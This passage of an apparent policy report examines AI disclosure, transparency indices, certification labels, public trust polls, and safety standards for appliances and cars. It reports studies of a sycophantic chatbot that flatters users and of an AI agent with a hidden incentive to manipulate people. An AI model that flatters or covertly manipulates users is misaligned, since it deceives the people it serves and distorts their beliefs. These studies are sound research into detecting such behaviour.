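| Companies | Average score |
|---|---|
| IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs | 78 |
| Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta, Alibaba | 36 |
| Mistral, Midjourney, xAI | 15 |

Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that IBM scored 95, the highest result in any year, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Average scores were 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024, so voluntary disclosure appears to have risen and then fallen in 2025. Part of the fall occurred because the researchers replaced some indicators and made others stricter that year. But some companies did become more secretive. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed the computing power and energy behind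 its model in 2024 but not in 2025. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell from 74 to 30 per cent.

Even companies that publish many test results disclose too little about them. Many companies gave outsiders too little detail to repeat their evaluations, and none adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the test questions. A buyer therefore can't tell whether a high score reflects ability or memorised answers.

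The index measures only disclosure, so a company could publish terrible robustness results and still earn the points. It also covers models that have since been replaced, such as OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 3.

The three highest scorers all sell mainly to businesses. Wan and colleagues doubt that market forces will make companies more open about many of the subjects they keep most secret, and suggest that governments consider requiring disclosure.

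### Whether more detail confuses people

Disclosure can inform only people who understand it. Saxon and colleagues studied this with 55 abstracts of research conference papers, each describing a language system for the general public, such as a news aggregator or a language-learning game. Four doctoral students rated how well each abstract explained the system's task, workings and data. Ten crowd workers then read each abstract, rated their own understanding and trust, and answered questions about phrases from it.

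The researchers also built automatic measures of transparency, so that future studies would not need experts to rate every text. One measure estimates how much of the full paper someone could reconstruct from its abstract. The language model GPT-2 reads the abstract and writes the sentences it expects to find in the paper. If p(t) is how common a three-word sequence t is, that sequence carries −log p(t) of information, so rare sequences count for more. Then:

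share recovered = information in the paper's sequences that GPT-2 reproduced / information in all the paper's sequences

A second measure compares how likely a text's wording is in general English and in academic papers, and scores plainer texts higher. Both measures correlated modestly with some of the experts' ratings, at about 0.3 to 0.4, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

Readers tended to trust a system more when its description explained the task well. The correlation was 0.33, so the quality of these explanations accounted for about 11 per cent of the variation in trust (0.33² ≈ 0.11). Readers also tended to feel that they better understood how the system worked when the description explained the task well, but not when it explained the system's workings well.

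Saxon and colleagues call the first of these connections illusory, because a detailed account of the problem of translating French into Arabic contains nothing about how the program does it. Readers of plainer texts felt they understood more, but the wording had no detectable effect on how much they remembered. To find out whether a notice works, a regulator should therefore test what people learned from it, not just ask them whether it was clear.

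The study was partly a response to Wolter Pieters's 2011 concern that too much information about a system can reduce both understanding and trust. If he is right, companies have a reason to withhold information. The 2021 results do not settle the question. Descriptions with more recoverable detail were associated with slightly higher trust and fewer concerns about fairness, but also with less agreement that the system's task was ethical. Saxon and colleagues could not explain the mixed results and wanted to repeat the study with more descriptions.

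With so few descriptions and so many correlations, some of the results may be due to chance. The crowd workers also spent an average of 35 seconds on each survey, reading text that academics had written for other academics. A notice written for customers might affect people differently.

### What happens when people admit using AI

*The Transparency Dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments in which more than 5,000 participants consistently trusted someone less after that person admitted using AI. The tasks ranged from writing messages to data analysis and art, and the people who admitted using AI included supervisors, subordinates and professors. The University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* gives examples in which trust fell by 16, 18 and 20 per cent.

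The trust penalty for disclosing AI use appeared however the disclosure was worded and whether it was voluntary or compulsory, in experiments published in OBHDP (2025). It was smaller but still present among people who liked technology or thought AI was accurate. Glessmer (2025) notes in a blog post about the research that participants even trusted an AI agent working alone more than a person who admitted using AI.

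In a 2026 follow-up, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, Schilke and Reimann looked for the reason by analysing written interviews and then running an experiment with invented situations. They found that people who disclose AI use seem less typical of their profession, less committed to the work and less authentic, and that these impressions lower trust. In one of their examples, a manager admits using ChatGPT to shortlist job candidates, and her colleagues may feel that she has avoided using her own judgement, even if the tool was fast and objective. A second experiment confirmed the pattern, although the same researchers ran it.

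Other teams have found similar penalties, but not in every case. *Uneven Use, Similar Trust* (2026) reviews experiments in which disclosure lowered trust in news but had both positive and negative effects in advertising. All the participants came from the United States, the Netherlands or Britain. *LLM or Human?* (2026) cites a study in which readers trusted the quality of a text just as much after learning that AI had been used, but considered its author less qualified.

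These experiments mostly concern trust in people, which limits what they can show about language systems. A teacher who admits that a program marked her students' essays may seem lazy, but a customer-service chatbot that identifies itself as AI doesn't risk that judgment. The 2025 results therefore don't show that Article 50's chatbot notice will reduce trust in chatbots.

### Labels on chatbots and news

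*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) describes an experiment in which people talked to a sycophantic chatbot, one that tends to flatter users and agree with them. Some saw no label, while others saw a banner that identified the chatbot as AI, warned that it was sycophantic, or gave that warning and explained how the sycophancy might affect them.

The plain AI label did not significantly change how people saw the chatbot. The specific warnings slightly reduced trust, lowering moral trust by 0.16 to 0.18 standard deviations and trust in the chatbot's performance by 0.11. They had little effect on how far people followed the chatbot's advice.

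A more specific disclosure had a much larger effect in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), where people talked to an AI agent with a hidden incentive to manipulate them. Participants who saw an interface that exposed the manipulation rated the agent's good intentions at 3.51 on average, compared with 5.02 among the others, a difference of 0.84 standard deviations. The disclosure also significantly reduced how far the agent changed their beliefs. Even after everyone learned about the hidden incentive at the end, the people who had seen the disclosure during the conversation rated the agent's advice lower.

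Trust in AI in general fell in both groups, which suggests that one bad system can damage the reputation of others.

In news, the amount of detail in a disclosure seems to matter. Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026), in *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, gave 40 people short articles that AI had edited or largely written. Some articles had no disclosure, and some had a single line, such as a statement that an AI tool had largely generated the text. Others had a longer disclosure, with a description of what the AI had done, a statement that human editors had reviewed the article, and an address for reporting errors.

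Trust and willingness to subscribe fell only with the detailed version. Both versions led people to check the articles' sources more often, and the detailed one had the larger effect. In interviews, about two-thirds of participants still preferred the detailed version, and most of the rest wanted a short notice with more detail on request. The specimen chatbot notice follows the short design, with a link to the full results.

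The sample was small. Everyone also read the articles without disclosure first, so some of the later changes could reflect tiredness or growing suspicion of the experiment. Besides describing the AI's work, the detailed version added an address for reporting errors, which might itself have made readers expect errors.

### When lower trust is the right result

According to the Commission's guidelines, the chatbot notice is partly meant to help people avoid relying on AI too much. By that standard, a fall in trust can mean the notice worked. The agent in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* did not deserve the higher rating, so a disclosure that left that rating unchanged would have failed.

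A fall in trust is useful only if trust falls more for bad systems than for good ones. Suppose people trust two chatbots equally, at 60 out of 100, although one answers 98 per cent of questions correctly and the other 70 per cent. If a label that says only "AI" lowers both scores to 50, people are more cautious but no better at choosing between them. If the companies publish test results that people can compare, trust might rise to 80 for the better chatbot and fall to 30 for the worse one. Average trust would then be 55, lower than before, but people would have a better idea of which chatbot to rely on.

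These figures are invented, but researchers could test the idea by giving people a good system and a bad one, with and without the results of a standard test, and measuring whether people trusted the good one more. Experiments that measure only whether disclosure lowers average trust cannot show this.

The penalty for honesty still matters, because it gives people a reason to hide their use of AI. Exposure by somebody else costs even more trust than an admission, according to the University of Arizona. If an admission costs d points of trust, exposure costs e points, and the chance of exposure is p, then hiding AI use costs less trust on average whenever:

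p × e < d, or p < d/e

If admitting AI use lowered trust by 16 points and being exposed lowered it by 24, for example, hiding it would lose less trust on average as long as the chance of exposure was below two-thirds. A legal duty to disclose makes hiding less attractive by adding a fine, and machine-readable marks do so by making hidden use easier to detect. A rule that applies to everyone also stops companies that hide their use from taking customers from those that disclose it, although it may not remove the loss of trust. Schilke and Reimann are unsure whether that loss will fade as AI becomes more common.

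### Experts and journalists as readers

One objection to these experiments is that they tested the wrong readers. Few people will study a model card, but a journalist can compare ten of them and report that one company's grader marks down colloquial English, and a school's purchasing officer can refuse to buy that grader. On this view, disclosure works if it makes products better or helps a few experts warn everyone else, even if most users never see it. Knowles and Richards made a similar argument when they called for documents written for auditors.

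The Transparency Index partly supports this reply. Its first edition in 2023 received press coverage, and Wan and colleagues report that it influenced the AI Act's transparency requirements for general-purpose models and a bill in the US Congress. Every company that took part in both 2023 and 2024 published new information in the second year. However, these changes in disclosure and policy do not show that any product became safer.

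Experts also need access to the documentation. Under the separate code for general-purpose models, much of it goes to the EU's AI Office, national authorities and companies that build on the models, but not to journalists. For disclosure to work through experts, a minimum rule would have to make at least the test results public, in a form that lets outsiders repeat the tests.

The reply works less well for the chatbot notice, because nobody else can tell a customer during a conversation about a disputed bill that she is talking to a machine.

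## Whether standards and certification raise public trust

Most Americans distrust the people who run AI companies, and even more want those companies to meet independent safety standards. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll of adults published on 30 September, 45 per cent had no trust at all in the leaders of AI companies and another 29 per cent had little. Eighty-six per cent supported requiring AI developers to meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development, and 9 per cent were opposed.

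Support for a rule does not predict how people will feel once it exists, so these results do not show that standards would create trust. A parent may want compulsory safety checks on school buses because she distrusts the bus company, and still drive her child to school after the company passes them. To learn how standards affect trust, researchers have to compare people's reactions to certified and uncertified systems, and several teams have now tried this.

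### Distrust in late 2026

Americans do not have much faith in politicians to handle AI either. The polling centre AP-NORC interviewed 2,140 adults between 24 and 28 September 2026. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 23 per cent trusted the Democrats to handle AI better and 21 per cent the Republicans, while 39 per cent thought neither party could do a good job.

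Somebody has to write and enforce standards, so it matters whom the public trusts to do it. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an October poll, asked people to pick the three bodies they would most trust to regulate AI.

| Body | Share who picked it |
|---|---|
| Independent experts outside government and the AI industry | 48% |
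| A new federal agency for AI | 33% |
| AI companies | 21% |
| An international organisation | 21% |
| None of the bodies listed | 17% |

Independent experts came first, which is encouraging for supporters of outside certification. Yet even with three choices, about half the public did not pick them. "Independent experts" is also an attractive description, but a real certifier would have a name, a history and probably paying clients. People might trust it less once they learned that the companies it checks pay its fees, as California's new law allows.

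The polls also suggest that people worry mostly about things a robustness test would not address. When Navigator asked people for their two most serious concerns, 44 per cent chose safety and security, a category that covers cyberattacks, scams, dangerous weapons and threats to humanity. Thirty-five per cent chose economic harm, such as job losses, and the same share chose effects on society, such as fake content and students failing to learn. A standard for essay graders that handle dialect badly could be well worth having without easing anyone's fear of losing their job.

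### Whether the public had trust to lose

Standards can restore trust only if it was once higher. The Pew Research Center surveyed 5,273 American adults between 12 and 18 October 2026, and Park (2026), in *Americans’ Views of AI Turned More Negative in 2026*, describes growing worry that AI is moving too fast. Young adults accounted for much of the rise in concern about the environment and education. According to Navigator Research, the share of Americans who want more regulation of AI rose from 60 to 66 per cent between December 2025 and October 2026.

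Other opinions have hardly changed. In September, 53 per cent of the people Quinnipiac polled expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, about the same as in March.

These trends show a mood that was already poor and got somewhat worse. They cover only months, and they track worry and support for regulation rather than trust. Someone can become more worried about the electricity that data centres use and still rely on a translation app as much as before.

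In the Navigator poll, 40 per cent of frequent AI users were more hopeful than anxious about it, and 26 per cent were more anxious than hopeful. Among people who seldom or never used AI, only 11 per cent were mainly hopeful and 58 per cent were mainly anxious. A few in the second group may have given up on AI after a bad experience, but most cannot have lost their trust that way. A standard would have to build their trust from very little, and they are also the people least likely to see a label on a product.

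All four polls come from the United States, so they cannot show whether Europeans, who already live under the AI Act, feel differently.

### Experiments in which a label raised trust

*Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (Scharowski, Benk and colleagues, 2023) describes one of the first experiments on the subject. The researchers surveyed 302 people in Switzerland, matched to the census by age and gender. Each person picked one high-stakes use of AI (medical diagnosis, hiring or loan approval) and one low-stakes use (music suggestions, route planning or price comparison), and rated both from 0 to 100. The researchers then introduced the Digital Trust Label, a real Swiss label with 35 criteria on security, data protection, reliability and fair treatment of users. Participants rated the same two systems again, on the understanding that both had earned the label.

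| Rating | Without the label | With the label | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, high-stakes use | 49.4 | 58.5 | 9.1 |
| Trust, low-stakes use | 66.7 | 73.3 | 6.6 |
| Willingness to use, high-stakes use | 52.9 | 61.3 | 8.4 |
| Willingness to use, low-stakes use | 71.5 | 76.1 | 4.6 |

The label raised trust somewhat, but on average people still trusted a certified system for hiring, loans or diagnosis less than an uncertified one for music, routes or prices.

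Scharowski and colleagues conclude that the label had more effect where the stakes were high. For trust, the evidence for this is thin. People's ratings of high-stakes systems also varied more, and if you divide each average rise by the standard deviation of the individual changes, the results are almost identical:

high stakes: 9.12 / 17.92 ≈ 0.51

low stakes: 6.57 / 13.26 ≈ 0.50

Ratings of low-stakes systems also started higher, so they had less room to rise. The difference in willingness to use the systems is more convincing, at 0.48 against 0.27 on the same measure.

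A more serious weakness is that the survey had no control group. Everyone rated the systems, learned about the label and rated them again, so it must have been fairly obvious what the researchers hoped to find. Just before the second rating, the researchers also asked participants whether a label would make them more likely to accept an AI's decision, and 71 per cent said yes. Some of the nine points may reflect those participants' wish to give a score consistent with that answer.

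De Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Black Boxes*, avoided this problem by randomly assigning people to see a label or not. In the first two studies, participants imagined applying for a job at a company that used an invented AI system called MyJob to decide whom to interview. One version of the label was a plain badge, and a more detailed one listed seven requirements for trustworthy AI. The third study used the detailed label and added invented systems for recommending music and television series and for university admissions.

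Participants answered on seven-point scales. The researchers measured trust in the system's competence ("MyJob is competent") separately from trust in its good intentions ("MyJob cares about my well-being"). The table shows the average effect on trust in competence and on people's intention to use the system.

| Study | Participants | Label | Trust in competence | Intention to use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
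| 1 | 128, mostly in Germany | Plain | +0.95 | +1.10 |
| 2 | 232, mostly in Germany | Plain | +2.06 | +2.21 |
| 2 | The same study | Detailed | +2.63 | +2.46 |
| 3 | 846, mostly in Britain | Detailed | +0.79 | +0.64 |

The direction of the effect is consistent, and random assignment makes it hard to attribute all of the effect to people trying to please the researchers. But its size varied widely. The plain label had more than twice the effect in the second study that it had in the first, although the invented system and the label were the same. The detailed label's effect on trust in competence fell by more than two-thirds when the researchers tested it on a larger sample that roughly matched the British population. That smaller figure is probably the better starting point for predicting the effect on ordinary people.

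In the third study, the stakes had no detectable effect on how much the label raised trust. People recognised that a job application mattered more than a playlist, but the increase was about the same for both.

The wording may have enlarged the effects in that study. The unlabelled systems came with a sentence saying they had not received a certification label, so participants could have thought they were comparing a certified system with one that had failed certification. In a shop or on a phone, uncertified products normally carry no such notice.

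In these experiments, a convincing badge and a short description of a panel of experts raised people's opinion of MyJob's competence, even though MyJob does not exist and nobody had tested it. They would presumably do the same for a hiring system that discriminated against applicants who write in a second language. This is a good reason to protect certificates against fraud and lenient testing, because people may not notice when a certificate has become meaningless.

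### Experiments in which it did not

Other researchers have found little or no effect. Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues (2024) tested several kinds of seal in a preregistered online study, *In seal we trust?*, and found that in general the seals did not affect trust. Participants did trust the AI system more when they trusted the institution that had issued the seal.

One would expect that result if trust depends on institutions, as Knowles and Richards argue. But it could also arise because some people are readier than others to trust both organisations and machines, and so would rate both the issuer and the system highly. An experiment that gave everyone the same seal but varied the issuer at random could separate the two explanations.

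Participants in the same study wanted verification of AI systems most, even though they understood seals for mathematical verification least. People seem able to want a guarantee without knowing what it would cover. Similarly, they support safety standards in polls without being able to judge what those standards should contain.

*Formal verification for roboadvisors* (Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues, 2025) tested such a guarantee directly. The study asked 520 people in Germany to imagine inheriting €100,000 and deciding how much to hand to an adviser at an online bank. Some dealt with a robo-adviser, a program that invests people's money, with no stated quality check. Others dealt with a version certified by TÜV, the German inspection organisation best known for checking cars, or a version with a mathematical proof that it worked correctly. A control group had a human adviser.

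| Adviser | Trust (1 to 5) | Average investment | Median investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| FinBot, no quality check | 3.16 | €51,673 | €50,000 |
| FinBot, certified | 3.06 | €54,454 | €50,000 |
| FinBot, mathematically proved | 3.04 | €56,020 | €65,000 |
| Holger Müller | 3.27 | €59,696 | €62,500 |

Neither the certificate nor the proof raised stated trust. Given the number of participants and the spread of their answers, the true increase from either one is very unlikely to be more than about 0.1 points on the five-point scale.

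The investments are harder to interpret. The median was €15,000 higher for the proved version of FinBot than for the other two, and Tausch and colleagues suggest that a proof might influence what people do without changing what they say. But people tended to choose round numbers such as €50,000 and €80,000, so a few different choices can move the median a long way. The averages differed by only about €4,300. By a rough calculation from the spread of answers, the true effect of the proved version compared with the unchecked one could be anything from €3,000 less invested to €12,000 more. The experiment was too small to show whether proof changes investment, and the money was imaginary.

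People who read about the mathematical proof did, however, feel they had a clearer idea of how FinBot worked, with an average rating of 3.30, compared with 2.95 for those whose text mentioned no quality check. The text explained very little about how the program invests, so this feeling may have been mostly an illusion. Saxon and colleagues found something similar with descriptions of language systems.

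### When a certified system makes mistakes

Certification raises people's expectations, so they may be more disappointed when a certified system fails than when an uncertified one does. If so, standards could damage trust in the long run, because every certified system will sometimes make mistakes.

Magdalena Wischnewski, who also worked on the studies of seals and robo-advisers, ran the best-known experiment on this with three other researchers. RC Trust's *Magdalena Wischnewski* lists it among the papers of the 2026 CHI conference, a large meeting on how people use computers. The results here come from *Certified But Imperfect*, a summary of the paper by the consultancy OwnYourAI. The researchers had 644 people work with an AI system that identified bacterial infestation. Some participants used a certified system and others an uncertified one, and the systems varied in reliability.

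When a system was certified, people trusted it more before using it (3.53 against 3.19) and were slightly less vigilant (3.67 against 3.87). They could not yet know whether their system would be reliable, so the certificate made them less watchful of unreliable systems as well as reliable ones.

After people had used the system, the certificate no longer directly affected their trust or vigilance. How well the system had worked mattered most. The certificate still affected trust indirectly, because people with an unreliable certified system felt more let down, and this disappointment lowered their trust. OwnYourAI gives no figure for the size of this indirect effect.

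A certified system may lose more trust when it fails because it started with more, and still end up trusted about as much as an uncertified one. Suppose, using invented figures, that trust starts at 3.5 for a certified system and 3.2 for an uncertified one, and both perform so badly that trust falls to 2.8. The certified system has lost 0.7 points and the other 0.4, but people end up trusting them equally. The published pattern is closer to this than to one in which certification leaves a failed product much less trusted than it would otherwise have been.

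The certificate also had the unexpected benefit of making participants more likely to follow an unreliable system's correct advice. People who catch such a system in a few errors may start to ignore it altogether, even when it is right. A full assessment would also require knowing how often participants followed its wrong advice.

The robo-adviser study provides a second test. After choosing their investment, participants learned that their adviser had either gained 10 per cent a year for five years or lost 3 per cent a year. Trust was 1.25 standard deviations lower among those who had lost money. Tausch and colleagues expected a loss to reduce trust most in the certified and proved advisers, but found no clear evidence of this and, if anything, trust in Holger Müller may have fallen most.

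The two studies may not conflict. The certificate had not raised participants' trust in FinBot, so they had no inflated expectations for the loss to disappoint. They also learned that bad market conditions had contributed to the loss, whereas people using the system for bacteria had seen its performance for themselves.

The results give regulators a reason to state clearly what a certificate covers. A school that knows its certified essay grader passed a test that allows for some errors will be less surprised by a wrong mark than a school that believes the grader never makes mistakes. But the certificate will probably also reassure the better-informed school less in the first place.

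### Why the results conflict

The certifier's reputation doesn't explain the pattern by itself. In the largest study by de Almeida and colleagues, a seal from an unnamed foundation raised trust considerably, while one from TÜV, which almost every German driver knows, did not raise trust in FinBot. The foundation did borrow some authority, since participants read that its criteria came from a European Commission expert group. But the result shows that a seal from an unknown body can raise trust, at least among people who had just encountered it.

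The wording looks more important. The text about the certified FinBot included a warning that certification "does not ensure that FinBot functions correctly", and the text about the proved version had a similar warning about its working standards. The MyJob label had no such warning and described the system as meeting the criteria for trustworthy AI. Certificates may raise trust mainly when they seem to guarantee more than they can. No experiment has yet tested this by adding and removing the warning. Such a test would be cheap and would help anyone designing a label.

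How much people already trust a system may also matter. Tausch and colleagues mention a theory from research on web seals that a seal helps only until a product reaches a certain level of trust. This could explain why a seal does little for a product people already like. It is less useful for explaining FinBot's results, because FinBot scored 3.16 out of 5 without a certificate and had plenty of room to improve.

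Stakes explain less about trust than one might expect. De Almeida and colleagues found the same effect for job applications and playlists, and the Swiss difference in trust mostly disappears after allowing for the spread of the ratings. Stakes do affect where people want a label. In the Swiss survey, 63 per cent preferred to have it on their high-stakes system and 22 per cent on the low-stakes one. But the stakes in these studies were weak because they were imagined, and nobody could really lose a job or an inheritance.

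Most of the evidence also concerns what people say. Participants were asked whether they intended to use MyJob, a product they will never encounter. The study of bacteria is the main exception, because people had to decide whether to accept the system's advice. In that study, the certificate's direct effect on trust disappeared once people had some experience with the system. This is only one experiment, but the result is plausible. A label is the best information people have when they know nothing else about a product, but after a month of using a translation app, they know how often it makes embarrassing mistakes.

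Wischnewski took part in all three studies that found no effect or a short-lived one, while other groups ran the studies with clearly positive results. There is no sign of anything improper on either side, but researchers' habits, such as how carefully they describe a certificate's limits, can influence results. It would help if more teams worked on this question and if each group repeated the other's experiment.

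### What people want from a certificate

Before their survey, Scharowski and colleagues interviewed 12 people about the Digital Trust Label. The interviewees liked the idea, especially because it would save them from checking a system's security and data protection themselves. They wanted to know who the auditors were, and wanted them to have no financial ties to the companies. One suggested a non-governmental organisation with no vested interest. Some worried about having too many labels, a problem they knew from organic food.

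Participants' main complaint, which is relevant to robustness, was that the label gave no information about how well an AI system performs. One participant suggested requiring a system to have given the right answer 99 per cent of the time rather than 80. Some feared that a label without accuracy figures could encourage blind trust. In the later survey, only 55 per cent agreed that the label dealt with their concerns about AI.

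The participants were asking for something like a pass mark, and they had trouble with vaguer criteria. Eleven of the 12 said "security" meant roughly what they had expected, but only two said so about "fair user interaction". A label that reads "tested on 1,000 essays with non-standard grammar" might be easier to understand than one that reads "fair", though nobody has compared the two.

OwnYourAI also summarises an interview study with experts and ordinary users. Both groups thought high-risk AI should have compulsory certification suited to its setting, with tests in real conditions, frequent checks and more government oversight. For medical systems, the experts wanted certifiers to assess the doctor and the AI together, since a good tool can lead to bad decisions if doctors misuse it. Assessing them together would be a sensible way to certify an AI scribe.

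These preferences are useful for designing a scheme that people would accept, but they do not show that it would raise trust, for the same reason that the opinion polls do not.

### Few of the systems used language

None of these experiments tested the kind of certificate that Tan and colleagues proposed, which would show that a language system can handle variations in how people write or speak. MyJob comes closest to an essay grader, because it has to process the language in application forms and CVs. But participants only read a description of MyJob and could not test it by submitting a CV in imperfect English.

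FinBot asked its customers questions in a simulated chat, but its certificate and proof were about investing. The system for identifying bacteria was not a language system.

The omission matters because people can judge language systems more easily than most other AI. A caller with a Glaswegian accent can tell within seconds whether an automated phone line has recognised her words, whereas a customer cannot tell whether a loan decision was correct. If experience affects trust more than certificates do, as the study of bacteria suggests, it should outweigh them even sooner with language systems. A certificate might persuade the caller to try the line once, but after that her trust would depend on whether it worked.

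Some language systems make mistakes that users cannot easily see. A patient does not read an AI scribe's notes, and a traveller who needs a translation usually can't check it. Certificates could have a more lasting effect on trust in these systems than in those whose mistakes are easy to see, and an undeserved certificate could do more damage. An experiment could use a real translation app that is good at one language and poor at another, and test whether a certificate for each language helps people rely on the app for the language it translates well.

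### From one person with a label to a whole public

The experiments suggest that a certificate often makes individuals trust an unfamiliar AI system more when they first read about it, although careful wording or a distrusted issuer can remove the effect. A minimum standard would affect a whole population over many years, and the result could differ for several reasons.

Everyone in an experiment sees the label, because the researchers put it in front of them. If a label raised trust by nine points, as in the Swiss survey, but only one person in five noticed it in daily life, the average rise would be:

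0.2 × 9 = 1.8 points

A voluntary label can also harm the reputation of products without one. Each participant in the third study by de Almeida and colleagues rated two systems. In one group, one of the two systems had the label, while in the other group neither did. People rated an unlabelled system's competence about 0.30 points lower if the other system had a label. The labelled system gained 0.79 points. If these figures held for a whole market in which a share s of products had the label, the average change in trust would be:

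0.79s − 0.30(1 − s)

This is negative until s reaches about 28 per cent, so a voluntary scheme could lower average trust in AI until about that share of products had joined. The real threshold could be quite different, because this estimate relies on one study of invented systems and assumes that people notice which products lack the label. The loss of trust is good if the unlabelled products are worse, but if they come from small companies that cannot afford certification, it is unfair to those companies and misleads their customers.

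Under a compulsory minimum, every legal product would meet the standard, so a label could no longer distinguish one from another, and there might be no label at all. The experiments compare certified systems with uncertified ones, so they are a better guide to voluntary certificates than to the appliance-style minimum. Nobody has tested how people feel when they know every system on sale has passed.

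A minimum standard might also affect trust in ways that no label experiment can measure. If fewer systems failed, fewer people would have bad experiences or read about other people's. Tan and colleagues had this effect in mind, and it would take years. Enforcement might also reduce trust, because it would produce news of regulators withdrawing products that people had been using.

Researchers could study this when the EU's rules for high-risk systems start to apply in December 2027. They would need to ask the same people about the same kinds of system before and after that date, in EU countries and in similar countries outside. Suppose average trust in automated grading rose from 40 to 46 points inside the EU and from 41 to 44 outside it. The estimated effect of the rules would be:

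(46 − 40) − (44 − 41) = 3 points

The estimate would be wrong if something else affected only one group of countries, such as a grading scandal in France, so the survey should also ask whether people have used AI graders and whether they have heard of the rules. If trust rose only among people who knew about the rules, reassurance would be the likely cause. If it rose just as much among parents who had never heard of the AI Act but whose children used the graders, better products would be a more plausible explanation. The first round of interviews must happen before the rules apply, which leaves about a year.

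## What safety standards in other industries achieved

Europe's rules for high-risk AI cannot show results before 2028, but appliances, cars, food and aircraft have had safety standards for decades. Much more is known about these standards' effect on harm than on trust, because governments count deaths but have seldom asked people whether they trust these products.

### Household appliances

Fires and electric shocks prompted the early electrical safety rules. In 1893 American insurers sent an engineer, William Merrill, to inspect the wiring at the Chicago World's Fair, and a year later he founded the testing laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories. The modern international standard for household appliances is IEC 60335-1, which Tan and colleagues took as their model for language systems. The Bureau of Indian Standards adopted the 2020 edition unchanged as *Household and Similar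 Electrical Appliances* (2024).

One test in the appliance safety standard measures leakage current, the electricity that could pass through someone touching the appliance. The tester runs a heating appliance at 1.15 times its rated power for as long as it would run under the least favourable conditions of normal use. If the appliance relies on double insulation and has no earth wire, the tester places metal foil, at most 20 by 10 centimetres, against the casing in place of a hand. The peak current must not exceed 0.35 milliamps. The tester then disconnects the appliance and immediately applies a high voltage to the insulation for one minute (3,000 volts for reinforced insulation in a 230-volt appliance). The insulation must not break down.

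Handles that people hold continuously also have limits. Bare metal can be at most 30°C warmer than the room and thick plastic at most 50°C warmer, because metal passes heat to the skin faster. These are the 2020 figures, and IEC's *Amendment 1* has since updated the table they come from.

These tests cover the worst case, which takes little searching to find. A motor-operated appliance, for example, is tested at the least favourable voltage between 94 and 106 per cent of its rated value, which a few measurements will identify. The ways of writing a history essay don't fall along a scale like that, so a tester can't find the worst case the same way.

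The general standard works with a separate part for each type of appliance, and committees can tighten it for vulnerable users. CENELEC's *Household and similar electrical appliances* (2023) sets stricter European limits for products likely to attract children, such as those with a cartoon face. If such a product weighs less than 4 kilograms and stands within 85 centimetres of the floor, its bare metal surfaces may warm by at most 38°C. The usual limit for the metal casing of a motor-operated appliance is a rise of 48°C.

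Countries check compliance differently. In India, makers need a licence to use the official mark, and the Bureau of Indian Standards (2025) specifies the model and electrical rating on each licence. In the EU, most makers declare for themselves that their products comply. Self-assessment is less risky for a kettle than for an essay grader, because any competent laboratory can buy the same model and repeat the test.

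Electrocution at home has become rare in rich countries, but safer wiring and devices that cut the power when current leaks also spread during this period, so it is hard to say how many lives the appliance standard, IEC 60335-1, saved. There also appear to be no surveys of trust in appliances from before and after the standard. People clearly rely on their kettles, but that may be because kettles have worked for decades. Most users have probably never heard of the standard, and its Indian edition states that compliance is "not in itself a complete guarantee" of safety.

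### Seat belts and crash tests

Road deaths in Britain reached a peacetime peak of almost 8,000 in 1966. Davenport dates compulsory front belts in new cars from the same year. The British standard made belts strong, but in the early 1980s only about four in ten drivers wore them. After Britain made wearing front belts compulsory in 1983, the share rose to about 95 per cent. The statisticians Andrew Harvey and James Durbin estimated in 1986 that the law had reduced deaths by about 18 per cent among drivers and 25 per cent among front-seat passengers.

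Simple arithmetic suggests a larger effect. If a belt cuts the wearer's risk of death by 45 per cent, then for every 100 people who would die if nobody wore one:

deaths when 40% wear belts = 100 × (1 − 0.40 × 0.45) = 82

deaths when 95% wear belts = 100 × (1 − 0.95 × 0.45) ≈ 57

That is a fall of about 30 per cent. The real fall may have been smaller because the few people who still refused belts were the most likely to crash. Drivers may also have taken more risks once they felt safer. Deaths did rise among pedestrians and cyclists, but researchers disagreed about why.

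Britain required cars to have front seat belts 17 years before it required people to wear them. For rear seats the gap was only four years, from 1987 to 1991. Safeguards for language systems can also go unused if nobody enforces them. Ontario's instructions to check an AI scribe's notes, for example, are unenforced, so they protect patients only when clinicians choose to follow them.

Crash-test ratings came later and work through disclosure. The US government began publishing results in 1979, and the European programme Euro NCAP followed in 1997. Euro NCAP crashes cars at a higher speed than the law requires and rates them with stars. It buys the cars anonymously or picks them from the production line, so a maker cannot send a specially strengthened car.

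The Rover 100 was legal to sell in 1997, but in crash tests it earned only one star for protecting adults. Sales collapsed, and Rover stopped making it that year. Carmakers had complained that four stars were impossible, but a Volvo earned four within months.

Euro NCAP also keeps making its tests harder. The Fiat Punto received five stars in 2005 and none in 2017, although the car had changed little. An undated rating would therefore mislead buyers, as would an undated score for a language system.

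Car safety ratings correspond to injury risk in real crashes. Swedish road safety researchers Anders Lie and Claes Tingvall compared cars that had hit each other, and reported in 2002 that the risk of serious or fatal injury was about 30 per cent lower in cars with three or four stars than in cars with two stars or no rating. They found no clear difference in minor injuries. Comparing cars in the same crash helps rule out differences in crash severity, but safer cars may also attract more careful drivers.

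Britain now has about 1,600 road deaths a year, with roughly three times as much traffic as in 1966. Vehicle standards, drink-driving laws, better roads and better emergency care all helped reduce deaths. As with appliances, no comparable surveys measured public trust before and after these changes. The Rover's sales suggest that buyers believed the testers, but sales of one model can't show whether people came to trust cars in general.

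### Food after BSE

The British government spent years assuring people that beef was safe, despite an epidemic of the cattle disease BSE. In March 1996 it announced a probable link between BSE and a fatal human brain disease, which has since killed 178 people in the UK. The agriculture ministry had been responsible for both supporting farmers and protecting consumers. In April 2000 the government gave food safety to the new Food Standards Agency, partly to restore public confidence.

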